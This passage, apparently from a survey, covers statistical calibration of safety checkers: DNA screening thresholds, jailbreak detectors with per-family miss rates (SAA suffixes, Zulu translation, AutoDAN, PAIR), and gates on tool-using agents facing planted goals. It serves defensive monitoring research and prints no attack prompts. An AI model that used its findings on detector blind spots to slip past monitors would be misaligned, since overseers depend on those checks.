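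The similarity measure was also deliberately basic. It counted exact matches of five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, whereas standard search tools tolerate gaps and substitutions. The 100% false-alarm rate is therefore weak evidence about the screening companies use.

### How many hazards a strict target needs

The ten tests used a mean of 55.5 calibration hazards. With that many, the lowest miss rate the average guarantee can support is 1/(55.5 + 1), or 1.77%. To guarantee a lower rate, the threshold must block everything, however good the score is.

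The 5% target is above this floor, but the guarantee for it holds only on average. With calibration sets of this size, the deployed threshold has a 21% to 27% chance of missing more than 5% of hazards, even if future hazards are like those in the calibration set. None of the ten sets reached the 59 hazards needed for 95% confidence of meeting the target.

The formulas from the driver warnings and fire alarms give these minimums for stricter targets:

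| Target miss rate (α) | Average guarantee | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

Hasan proposes a miss rate of 0.1% as a goal for deployment and estimates that UniProt's roughly 6,000 reviewed toxins would supply about 1,800 calibration hazards per test. That is enough to guarantee the rate on average, but guaranteeing it with 95% confidence would require using about half of all the toxins for calibration. For a miss rate of 0.01%, even all the toxins would be too few for either guarantee.

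These minimums assume independent hazards, but toxins from the same family resemble each other. If a company wants to catch toxins from families it has never seen, the number of families in its calibration data matters more than the number of toxins. One toxin from each of 19 families would be enough to keep the average miss rate on a toxin from a new family to 5%, provided that the new family is exchangeable with the old ones. A 0.1% target would take 999 families, and 6,000 toxins probably come from far fewer. Hasan concludes that the main obstacle is a shortage of calibration data. That seems right, but adding more toxins from families already in the data would help little.

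### What zero misses show

A test with few hazards can easily produce no misses even if the true miss rate is high. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 45% for the smallest left-out family, which has five hazards, and 10% for the largest, which has 29.

The ten tests missed none of the 138 left-out hazards. Hazards from one family are likely to be caught or missed together, so it is more cautious to treat each family as a single trial. With no misses in ten families, the upper limit on the share of families in which such a test would find a miss is 26%. Treating the 138 hazards as independent trials of one fixed checker would give an upper limit of 2.1% on the miss rate, but each test also used a newly trained checker with its own threshold.

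### The total-variation correction

Leaving out a family breaks exchangeability, so the 5% guarantee does not cover the left-out hazards. Hasan therefore adds a correction:

average miss rate ≤ α + TV.

TV is the total-variation distance between the distributions of the calibration scores and the test scores. It is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Hasan's estimates of TV ranged from 19% to 44%, which put the claimed bound between 24% and 49%.

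The formula is correct if TV is the true total variation distance between the score distributions of old and new hazards. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a short proof. The probability of any event differs by at most TV between the two distributions, so at any fixed threshold, the probability of scoring below it is at most TV higher for new hazards than for old ones. Old hazards score below the calibrated threshold with an average probability of at most α, so new hazards do so with an average probability of at most α + TV. The proof requires the new hazard to be independent of the calibration set.

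Hasan cites a more general theorem from *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022). The theorem makes no assumption about how the cases depend on each other. It measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes when the new case swaps places with a calibration case. For independent cases, that distance can be almost twice TV. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to graded losses and notes that the true size of the correction is typically unknown.

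Hasan estimated TV by comparing 50-bin histograms of the two sets of scores, and acknowledged that the result is not an upper bound. The estimate can be too high because five hazards fill at most five bins, so their histogram would look very different from that of 58 calibration hazards even if both sets came from the same distribution. This may partly explain why the five largest estimates all came from families with 13 or fewer hazards. The estimate can also be too low. If 20% of a family's toxins scored near zero, a sample of five would include none of them 33% of the time, and the histogram would not show those low scores.

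The reported distance may also be wrong for hazards, because Hasan describes comparing calibration and test scores without limiting the comparison to hazards. If the histograms included harmless records, which made up two-thirds of the data, the distance among hazards could be up to three times the reported figure.

A better estimator would not solve the problem. Hore and Barber (2026) prove in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* that no useful upper confidence bound on total variation distance exists for continuous scores without further assumptions. Any valid 95% bound must equal 1, its maximum, at least 95% of the time, even if the two distributions are identical. Two samples of continuous scores share no values, so even large samples cannot rule out that the distributions do not overlap at all. Adding the same kind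 of random noise to both samples makes a useful bound possible, but the bound applies to a checker only if the checker also adds that noise to its scores.

For a threshold rule, it is enough to bound the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the shares of old and new hazards that score below the threshold, rather than the full TV. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, prove corrections based on a closely related distance that is never larger than TV, but they call the practical value of such corrections for conformal prediction debatable. Labelled samples can bound such a gap, but with 29 new hazards the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality adds a margin of about 25 percentage points.

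All these estimates require labelled hazards from the new family, and a company that has those can count the threshold's misses directly. The table compares the two approaches for four of the families.

| Hazards in the left-out family | Claimed bound, α + estimated TV | 95% upper limit from zero misses |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 24.3% | 9.8% |
| 22 | 34.5% | 12.7% |
| 11 | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 49.4% | 45.1% |

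The limit from counting is lower for all ten families, and it is valid as long as the tested hazards are independent draws from their family. Neither approach gives a limit for a family with no labelled members.

### Collecting and weighting hazards

The most direct way to certify a lower miss rate is to look for hazards deliberately. If one order in 10,000 were hazardous, a company would have to label about ten million random orders to find 999 hazards. Collecting them from a database takes far less work. It leaves few safe examples, but as with the driver warnings, that is not a problem.

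Targeted collection adds the assumption that the collected hazards score like those in future orders. Little evidence supports this assumption in DNA screening, since Hasan tested database records rather than orders. According to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's project *Enabling Quality, Measurable Synthetic DNA Sequence Screening*, companies lack tools to evaluate how well their screening performs. Synthetic hazards could increase the number of examples, but they make the assumption harder to defend.

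A company can go further with importance sampling, labelling extra hazards of the kinds the checker is most likely to miss and giving each of them less weight in calibration. As in patient triage, each weight is a ratio, here a kind's share of the hazards people order divided by its share of those in the calibration data. Barber and colleagues note that these ratios must be known or well approximated. A company knows how it sampled its own data but not which hazards people will order. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) warns that a small error in the estimated denominator can cause a large error in the ratio. If a family of hazards is absent from the calibration set, no weighting can represent it.

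Even with correct weights, the company still needs many known hazards. Suppose 90% of future hazards are of kinds that are easy to detect. To keep the overall miss rate at 0.1%, the checker can miss at most 0.11% of the easy hazards, even if it catches every difficult one. Certifying that rate on average takes 899 easy hazards. Extra difficult cases help to place the threshold where misses are likely, but they can replace easy cases only if the company assumes that the checker almost never misses easy hazards.

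### Reusing and pooling hazards

Hasan used 30% of the hazards for calibration and the rest for training. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, uses all of them for both. For each new order, it adds the order to the training data labeled as a hazard, retrains the checker, and ranks the order's score among those of the known hazards. If the order is a hazard and exchangeable with the others, every rank is equally likely, so the average guarantee holds.

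Full conformal prediction also assumes that training treats all hazards alike, however they are arranged in the data. This is the easiest of these assumptions to verify, because a company can inspect its own code. The two signals that compare a DNA order with known toxins would also have to treat all hazards alike. Retraining for every DNA order would be too slow for a large model but is feasible for a logistic regression on three signals. In Hasan's tests, full conformal prediction would have made 171 to 195 hazards available for calibration and lowered the floor from 1.77% to between 0.5% and 0.6%, which is still too high for a 0.1% target.

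Barber and colleagues describe two compromises that need less computation, jackknife+ and CV+, which train several models, leaving out one example or one batch each time. Their proven worst-case error is about twice the target, so a company that wants a proof would have to halve the target, which cancels much of the gain. Feldman and colleagues' flight monitor avoids this doubling because its nearest-neighbour score allows a more direct proof. Tong and colleagues keep training and calibration data separate but use the data to choose how to divide them, which reduces false alarms without changing the minimum number of calibration cases.

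Pooling adds hazards of related kinds to the calibration data, such as scorpion toxins for a threshold meant for spider toxins. Simple pooling assumes that both kinds score alike. Farinhas and colleagues relax this assumption by giving less weight to less similar cases. A lower weight reduces how much a case adds to the correction for non-exchangeability, but also how much it counts as data. The allowance for the unseen case is 1/(total weight + 1), so a thousand related hazards with a weight of 0.1 each give the same allowance as 100 fully relevant ones, about 1%.

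The weighted bound still includes an unknown distance, so pooling related hazards relies on a judgement that they are similar enough. Farinhas and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, electricity use and question answering. The results support the weighting when data drift gradually or similarity is easy to measure, but they provide no direct evidence about rare hazards.

### Extrapolating the tail of the scores

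A company could also try to predict how far hazard scores fall below the lowest one it has seen. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) develops a method of this kind for risks such as floods. The method fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the extreme end of a distribution, to the most extreme 5% of calibration scores, which for a DNA checker would be the lowest hazard scores. The fitted curve gives a threshold beyond the observed data, and the method uses the cautious end of a confidence interval to allow for errors in the fit.

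In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and target error rates from 0.1% down to 0.001%, the most cautious version met the target on average in almost every setting. But with 1,000 cases and the strictest target, its calculation had numerical problems in up to 85% of runs. Simpler fits without a confidence interval had too many errors when the calibration set was small.

Pasche and colleagues also predicted the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern, calibrating on ten years of data and testing on the next 38. Their method stayed within its target at every level, but the strictest target allowed only 1.4 errors in 38 years, so a moderate excess would have been very hard to detect.

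*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that the method's guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only in the limit of large samples and under certain assumptions. The most important assumption is that the unseen part of the tail continues the pattern of the observed part. This is doubtful for a checker like Hasan's, which tells the language models to give proteins with uninformative descriptions a neutral rating of 0.5. If one hazard in 1,000 has such a description, it may score far lower than a curve fitted to the other hazards would predict. Hasan's calibration sets are also much too small for this method, since 5% of 55 hazards is fewer than three scores.

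Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation on language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the probability that a model would give dangerous information in response to each of 100 to 1,000 prompts. They then fitted a line to the ten highest values, after rescaling, and used it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from the same source. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. That may be accurate enough to decide which risks to investigate first, but a method that underestimates the danger this often cannot certify a miss rate with 95% confidence.

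## Jailbreak detectors calibrated on red-teamed and synthetic prompts

Developers of language models can make as many harmful prompts as they like, unlike DNA-screening companies, which have too few known hazards. They can ask testers to attack the model (red-teaming) or have another model write the attacks. They use these prompts to build and calibrate jailbreak detectors, which flag prompts designed to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. With so many prompts, developers can meet the sample-size requirements, but the resulting bound covers only the kinds of prompts that the testers and models write, and real attackers may send different ones.

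### Why developers write their own attacks

Testing on a provider's real traffic would be the most accurate approach, but Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that privacy restrictions prevent it. Even a provider with access to its own logs has no history of attacks on a new product. Later, the easiest attacks to find in the logs are those a checker has already flagged, so a sample of them contains too few attacks that the checker missed.

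Piet and colleagues built a substitute dataset from public sources, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, because most jailbreaks changed slowly. But those verdicts can't be used to recalibrate the threshold, because every prompt the detector labels unsafe has scored above it, so a calibration sample labeled this way contains no misses.

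A miss-rate bound still holds when the calibration prompts differ from real attacks, as long as real attacks score below the threshold no more often than the calibration prompts do. If expert testers write subtler attacks than most real users, calibrating on their prompts causes extra false alarms but no extra misses. The bound fails when real attacks are harder to detect than the calibration prompts.

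### From curated prompts to real traffic

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that examine a language model's internal activity. MTK compares a prompt's representation in each layer with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how training on the prompt would change the model. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal, and the fourth is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. For comparison, they also tested a filter that flags improbable text. They ran all the tests on four small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the error rates may not apply to the classifiers that protect current commercial systems.

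They set each threshold from harmless prompts alone, as in the phishing filter, with false-alarm targets of 5% and 1%. They calibrated MTK at 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. Its false-alarm rate on real users' prompts from ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the target.

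Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% but increased the misses. On Llama-2, MTK's average miss rate across twelve jailbreak families rose from 3.5% to 43%. The earlier rate was low only because the detector was also flagging 24% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. At the 1% target, all four internal detectors had average miss rates of at least 58% on every model.

### Uneven coverage of jailbreak families

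The averages hide large differences. The table shows MTK's miss rates at the 5% false-alarm target, after calibration on real users' prompts.

| Jailbreak family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template with an added suffix) | 88.6% | 99.8% | 0% | 97.4% |
| Zulu (request translated into Zulu) | 96.6% | 24.8% | 31.2% | 89.2% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 89.2% | 25.6% |
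| PAIR (refined by another model) | 23.2% | 17.2% | 9.4% | 27.4% |
| Average of twelve families | 43.0% | 25.8% | 39.2% | 44.6% |

On Llama-2, MTK scored a random SAA prompt above a random harmless one 94% of the time, yet it missed 89% of SAA prompts. Most SAA prompts scored in a narrow band just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to raise false alarms from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught every SAA prompt.

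Adding examples of a missed jailbreak family to the detector's stored prompts can help, but it may make other families harder to detect. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama-3, this cut the SAA miss rate from 99.8% to zero but raised the average miss rate for the other eleven families from 21.5% to 27.3%. On Mistral, the average for the other families rose from 52.8% to 90.5%, and SAA also became harder to detect.

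Calibrating the miss rate on a pool of all attack families would not solve this. If SAA made up 4% of the pool, a threshold could miss every SAA prompt and still meet a 5% target. The checker would then almost never stop attackers who switched to SAA.

### One threshold for every known source

A developer can protect against changes in the mix by calibrating on each source of attacks separately and deploying the lowest of the resulting thresholds. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, prove the equivalent result for conformal prediction sets. Suppose source k has its own threshold t_k and makes up a share w_k of future attacks, and let M_k(t) be its miss rate at t. The lowest threshold, t, is no higher than any t_k, so it cannot miss more prompts from source k than t_k does. Therefore

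Σ w_k E[M_k(t)] ≤ Σ w_k E[M_k(t_k)] ≤ α.

The average guarantee thus holds for any fixed mixture of the known sources, whereas pooled calibration covers only the mixture in the calibration data.

A high-confidence guarantee that covers all sources together requires no correction for the number of sources. Each source has a limit, which is the highest threshold that truly misses at most 5% of its prompts. The hardest source is the one with the lowest limit, so a threshold within that limit is within all the others. The deployed threshold is no higher than the one calibrated on the hardest source, which exceeds that source's limit with probability at most δ. With δ at 5%, 59 independent prompts per source are enough, or 590 for ten sources. By comparison, ten hospitals that each kept their own threshold needed 1,040 cases. The high-confidence guarantee holds even if attackers learn which known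 source's prompts get through most often and use only that source.

As with harm types, the drawback is more false alarms, because a threshold low enough to catch SAA on Llama-3 would also apply to ordinary users' prompts.

### What known sources can show about a new one

None of this limits the miss rate for a new source. Its prompts could all score below the threshold, and data from other sources can't rule that out. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) allows some shifts beyond mixtures, but only if future inputs are of kinds that at least one source could have produced. Jailbreaks written in a code that no known source uses would fail this condition. The total-variation correction from DNA screening doesn't help either, because estimating it requires labelled prompts from the new source.

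A bound on the miss rate for a new attack source is possible if the sources are exchangeable, as if the known ones and the new one were drawn at random from a common population. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, develop methods for this case. One method, applied to attack sources, calculates a threshold for each known source and then applies the rank rule to those thresholds. With eleven known sources, the new source's own threshold has a 1/12 (8.3%) chance of being the lowest of the twelve. Otherwise, the lowest known threshold misses at most 5% of the new source's prompts. Lowering the 8.3% chance of failure to 5% takes 19 known sources, and more prompts from the same eleven would not reduce it.

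Leave-one-source-out testing checks how well a threshold carries over to an unseen source. The developer holds out each source in turn, trains and calibrates on the rest, and counts the misses on the held-out source. A high miss rate shows that the threshold does not carry over to that source. A low miss rate is weaker evidence that it will carry over to future sources, because attackers study existing defences before designing new methods, so the next source is not a random draw. The known sources can also closely resemble each other. Three of the twelve families in *Beyond AUROC* use the same persuasion technique and differ in which language model wrote the prompts, so holding out one would leave two near-copies in the calibration data.

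### Detecting that a source is new

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) try to detect when a stream of attacks no longer comes from any known source. They define a source as one attack method used against one model. For each prompt, they measure how far the model's internal representation is from those typical of each known source, and convert the distance into a conformal p-value using held-out prompts from that source. A small p-value is evidence that the prompt did not come from that source.

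The main detector, Persist-3, averages −ln p over the last ten prompts for each known source. It raises an alarm if the smallest average, which belongs to the best-fitting source, stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. Switching between known sources should therefore rarely cause an alarm, and after twelve prompts from a new source, the old source no longer affects the result. A second detector, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

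For a prompt from a known source, each p-value has the usual average guarantee. For an unseen source, Qian and colleagues prove that Persist-3's chance of detecting it approaches 100% as the averaging window grows, if the source is far enough from every known one. They also prove that no detector using only these p-values can recognise a new source whose p-values have the same distribution as a known source's. The method does not bound the checker's miss rate on either kind of new source.

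The tests covered 330 configurations of eleven attack methods and four models, with one method held out at a time. Each stream contained 1,000 prompts and switched to the held-out source halfway through. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches and SR-DKW 64.8%, and neither raised an alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. The 95% interval for Persist-3 is wide (33.5% to 62.7%) because the researchers resampled attack methods, and there were only eleven. Detection was almost perfectly correlated (0.98) with a method's distance from the nearest known one, so the undetected sources were those that resembled known ones. They could still be harmful, since the checker may use different features and give their prompts lower scores.

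A separate replay of 1,729 occurrences of successful attacks tested how much these detectors improve an existing filter. MTK alone stopped 39.7% of the attacks. Sending every prompt after an alarm for stricter review raised this to 47.1% with Persist-3 and 49.7% with SR-DKW. The two higher figures hold only if the review always prevents the harmful answer. The streams contained only attack prompts, and in mixed traffic, ordinary questions might look unlike every known attack and set off the alarm.

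### Near-duplicates and obvious examples

Synthetic prompts can make a calibration set look much larger than it is. A common method combines a few jailbreak templates with many harmful requests. If 20 templates and 50 requests give 1,000 prompts, and the checker tends to miss all or none of the prompts built on a template, the set contains little more information than 20 prompts. A standard formula for clustered samples puts the effective number at

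n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between misses within a template. With ρ at 0.5, the 1,000 prompts are worth about 39, fewer than the 59 needed for 95% confidence in a 5% miss rate. The formula is only a guide, because it describes the variance of an average and the exact rank rules require independent cases. Keeping one prompt per template is safer.

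The 500 released SAA prompts combine one underlying request with many different suffixes, so they could not show whether MTK's miss rates held for other requests. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a set with 850 different requests, and the miss rates were almost the same as on the original prompts. Removing the suffixes cut the miss rate to 6.5% on Llama-2 and 3.1% on Llama-3, so the suffixes were hiding the attacks on those models.

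Generators may also favour obvious cases. If real attacks include more subtle requests, the true miss rate is higher than the stated one, as in patient triage when the mix of unsafe cases changes. Reading the synthetic examples may not reveal this. In *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a conformal threshold set from realistic-looking generated images of Siberian huskies covered only 60% of real husky photographs, against a target of 95%.

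### Combining a few real attacks with many synthetic ones

Their remedy uses synthetic data within limits set by real data. For a checker, the rule becomes

t = max(t_α, min(t_pool, t_(α+ε))).

The threshold t_pool comes from real and synthetic prompts together, while t_α and t_(α+ε) come from real prompts alone, at target miss rates of α and α + ε. The operator uses t_pool if it lies between the other two, and otherwise uses whichever of them is closer. The threshold used is never higher than t_(α+ε), so the average miss rate is at most α + ε however bad the synthetic prompts are. If the synthetic prompts match real attacks, the average miss rate is at most α.

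An earlier method limits the influence of synthetic data in a similar way. In *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025) match the ranks of real and synthetic scores. They tested this with as few as 15 real images and 1,000 synthetic ones. With their settings and a 5% target, the worst-case average error comes to 1/16, or 6.25%. The bound holds even if the user selects synthetic examples for their similarity to the real ones, as long as the number selected is fixed in advance. Simply mixing the two kinds of data does not give this guarantee.

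With 15 real attacks, a 5% target and ε at 2%, both methods set the threshold at roughly the synthetic or pooled threshold or the lowest real score, whichever is lower. Using the lowest real score alone would give the same 6.25% guarantee, but with a 46% chance of missing more than 5% of attacks. Accurate synthetic prompts reduce that chance because the threshold is then seldom much too high, but the guarantee does not depend on this. Guaranteeing an average miss rate of at most 5% in the worst case still requires 19 real attacks. If the "real" examples are red-teamed prompts, the guarantee applies to attacks like those.

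### Wrong labels

Someone also has to decide which prompts are unsafe. Human and model judges both make mistakes, and their labels depend partly on how "unsafe" is defined. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 outputs that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three contained harm that a person could act on. They therefore treat their results as evidence of detecting attack prompts, not of preventing harmful outputs.

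In *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) adapt the umbrella algorithm used for the fire alarms to data with wrong labels. They assume that cases labelled unsafe are more likely to be unsafe than cases labelled safe, and that the labelling errors within each true class are unrelated to the scores. Ignoring the errors then doesn't cause too many misses, but it does cause extra false alarms, because safe prompts labelled unsafe tend to score low and pull the threshold down. In one of their simulations, 15% of the labels in each class were wrong. A threshold that missed 5% of the cases labelled unsafe missed only 0.6% of the truly unsafe ones, but flagged 70% of safe cases. With correct labels, a threshold with a 5% miss rate would have flagged 36%.

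Their correction estimates the true miss rate. If x is the share of prompts labelled unsafe that score below the threshold, and b is the share of those labelled safe that do, then

true miss rate = x − (1 − u)/(u − v) × (b − x).

Suppose u is 95%, v is 1% and b is 90%. When x is 5%, the true miss rate is about 0.5%, so the operator can raise the threshold. An operator who wrongly believes that u is 90% would raise it too far, until x was about 13.6%. If b stayed the same, the true miss rate would then be about 9.5%, nearly twice the target. Yao and colleagues therefore require figures that understate the error, and show in a simulation that even unbiased estimates are not good enough. Their theory also guarantees the stated confidence only approximately.

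If only 3 in 40 unsafe labels were right, the correction would multiply any error in (b − x) by at least 12, so relabelling the prompts would be more sensible. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) derives a corrected threshold for a simpler case, in which random labels replace a known share of the correct ones.

The assumption about judges is the weak point, because a judge is likely to make more mistakes on subtle prompts. Suppose 10% of unsafe prompts are so subtle that the judge labels them safe and the checker misses them too. These prompts never enter the unsafe calibration set, so a threshold that misses 5% of the remaining unsafe prompts misses 14.5% of all unsafe prompts. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) explains that a guarantee for noisy labels does not automatically extend to the true labels. The guarantee does extend on average if truly unsafe prompts score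 below the threshold no more often than prompts labelled unsafe, which is the same one-sided condition that applies to red-teamed prompts.

The judge's own confidence is a poor guide to its error rate. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined nine models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. WildGuard had the highest F1 score on jailbreak prompts, 92.8% on a combined measure of misses and false alarms, but its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 35 percentage points. To estimate u and v, a developer needs people to check a random sample of the judge's labels, and the estimates assume that those people are right.

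### What a reported recall can support

Suppose a laboratory reports in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, that its classifier has 99% recall on red-teamed prompts, an observed miss rate of 1%. If the laboratory fixed the threshold beforehand and measured recall on 1,000 independent prompts, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate for similar prompts is 1.7%.

If the prompts came from 20 templates, all ten misses could belong to one of them. One failure among 20 independently chosen templates is consistent with a failure rate of up to 22% among templates of that kind. A reader also needs the false-alarm rate on real traffic, since MTK had 96.5% recall but flagged nearly a quarter of harmless ToxicChat prompts. The date matters too, because the detector trained on the first month of 2023 data deteriorated quickly. Even then, the figure would describe prompts sent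 once, but a real attacker can rewrite a blocked prompt until a version gets through.

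## Tool-using agents and guarantees over many actions

An AI agent that proposes dozens of actions during one task gives the checker many chances to miss an unsafe one, as does an attacker who keeps rewriting a prompt. A low miss rate per action therefore offers little protection. If an agent under an attacker's control proposes 50 unsafe actions and the checker misses 5% of them independently, at least one will run in 92% of such tasks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows how to bound the share of episodes (complete task runs) in which any unsafe action runs.

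### Which rules need a checker

Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money. It must not email personal data to unapproved recipients, exceed a daily limit on transfers to any one person, or send anything after the user revokes its access. Ordinary code can enforce the last two rules exactly with a running total and a flag. Only the first rule needs calibration, because it depends on what counts as personal data and a learned checker has to score each email.

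A gate between the agent and its tools blocks every call that scores t or above. It has to decide before the call runs, because nobody can recall a payment or an email. Even with a perfect checker, the gate therefore cannot enforce rules such as "every payment is later confirmed", because it must allow or block the payment before anyone knows whether a confirmation will follow.

### Two ways to bound unsafe episodes

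Suppose an episode has at most H actions, and the user will accept a share R of unsafe episodes. The first method calibrates on single unsafe actions, as for the driver warnings, but with the stricter target

α = R/H.

An episode is unsafe if at least one unsafe action runs. By the union bound, the chance of this is at most the sum, over the H steps, of the chance that the action at that step is unsafe and runs. For a given threshold t̂, none of these chances exceeds the miss rate M(t̂), so

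P(unsafe episode given t̂) ≤ H × M(t̂).

Calibration keeps the average of M(t̂) at or below R/H, so the average share of unsafe episodes is at most R. This bound holds however misses within an episode depend on each other.

This bound is loose when most actions are safe. The sum over the steps equals M(t̂) times the expected number of unsafe actions, so if an episode of 50 actions contains two unsafe ones on average, a 2.5% miss rate is enough to meet a 5% episode target. But an attacker may be able to increase the number of unsafe actions, and dividing the target by H protects against this.

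The second method treats each episode as one calibration case. An episode's score is the lowest suspicion score among its unsafe actions, or infinity if it has none. At least one unsafe action gets through exactly when this episode score is below t, so the operator can apply the rank rule to episode scores with R as the target, without the factor H.

### An example with 50 unsafe actions

With a 5% episode target and 50 unsafe actions per episode, the first method needs a miss rate of 0.1% per action. That takes at least 999 unsafe calibration actions, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the lowest of their scores. The chance that a new episode has at least one miss depends on how the misses are related:

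| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any dependence between misses | at most 50 × 1/1,000 | 5.0% |
| Independent misses at 0.1% each | 1 − 0.999^50 | 4.9% |
| All 1,049 actions exchangeable, with a shared threshold | 50/(999 + 50) | 4.8% |

The last figure follows from comparing the scores of the n calibration actions and the m new ones. The threshold is the lowest calibration score, so the checker misses at least one new action exactly when a new action has the lowest score of all. If no scores tie, each of the n + m actions is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of at least one miss is m/(n + m).

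The expected number of misses is 0.05 per episode under both the second and third assumptions. A shared threshold slightly lowers the chance of at least one miss because misses tend to occur in the same episodes. When the calibration draw produces an unusually high threshold, the classifier may miss several of the 50 actions in one episode. The difference is so small that assuming independence instead of using the union bound gains little.

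The 4.8% is an average over calibration sets. If all actions are independent, there is a 36% chance that the deployed threshold lets more than 5% of episodes become unsafe.

### What each method needs

The minimum amounts of calibration data for a 5% episode target look very different:

| | Single actions, H = 50 | Whole episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Average guarantee | 999 unsafe actions | 19 episodes |
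| 95% confidence | 2,995 unsafe actions | 59 episodes |
| What must match future use | Scores of single unsafe actions | Entire episodes, including their length and mix of actions |

The saving in labels can be much smaller than it appears from the table. If each of the 19 episodes contained 50 unsafe actions, there would be 950 actions to label, almost as many as for the first method. But the first method's 999 actions should also come from separate episodes, for the same reason that a fire-alarm installer should keep one frame per fire, and running 999 episodes is much more work than running 19.

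Whole-episode calibration also avoids an unnecessarily strict threshold when the scores within an episode are similar. In the extreme case, all 50 unsafe actions get the same score, so the checker catches all of them or misses all of them. A 0.1% miss rate per action then leads to misses in only 0.1% of episodes, 50 times fewer than the user would accept, and the extra strictness causes more false alarms. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in predicting how a controlled system will move. It replaces the union bound over time steps with one score per trajectory, the largest of its weighted prediction errors.

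In exchange, whole-episode calibration makes stronger assumptions about future episodes. If each calibration episode contains two unsafe actions and an attacker later provokes 40 in one episode, the guarantee no longer applies. The first method still covers that episode if the 40 actions have scores like those of the actions used for calibration.

Ray's whole-episode bound also counts episodes without an unsafe action, so it depends on prevalence, like CORA's harm budget for phone agents. If 10% of episodes contain an unsafe proposal, a 5% limit allows unsafe actions to run in half of those episodes. An operator can avoid this by calibrating only on episodes that contain at least one unsafe action.

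### A robot that may spill rice

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, used whole trajectories to calibrate a stopping threshold for a robot that tilts an opaque bottle. The bottle may be empty or full of rice, and spilling rice is unsafe. Before each short sequence of movements, a learned model predicts the probability of a spill, and the robot stops if that probability reaches the threshold.

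The researchers recorded 50 spills and scored each by the highest spill probability predicted for the movements that caused it. With a 12% target, the rank rule allows five misses among the 50, for an average miss rate of 11.8%. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, the robot spilled rice seven times (14%), which is well within sampling error.

The false-alarm rate depended on the robot's sensors. With a camera alone, the robot did not pour in 82% of trials with an empty bottle. Adding a touch sensor, which gives some information about whether the bottle is full, reduced this to 40% with the same number of spills.

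Kim and colleagues ended each trial at a spill or at the first intervention, so their experiment could not show what the robot would have tried after the monitor stopped it. What an agent tries after being stopped matters a great deal for software agents.

### Why 23 checkers blocked everything

Ray tested 23 checkers, mostly general language models that rated the risk of an instruction from 0 to 100. The 132 instructions came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant in text the agent reads. In each of 500 random splits, Ray calibrated on one half of the data and tested on the other, then swapped the halves.

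At a 5% target, every checker blocked everything. The rule needs 19 unsafe examples for calibration, and half of the 35 available is only 17 or 18, so even a perfect checker would have failed this test. Calibrating on all 35 would have given a usable threshold for single actions but left no unsafe examples for testing. For episodes with 50 actions, even all 35 would be far too few.

At a 10% target, the threshold is the lowest of the 17 or 18 scores. At that threshold, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, missed 1% of unsafe instructions but blocked 78% of safe ones. Without ties, its average miss rate would have been above 5%, so several unsafe instructions probably shared the lowest score. Coarse scores caused a similar problem for the phishing filter.

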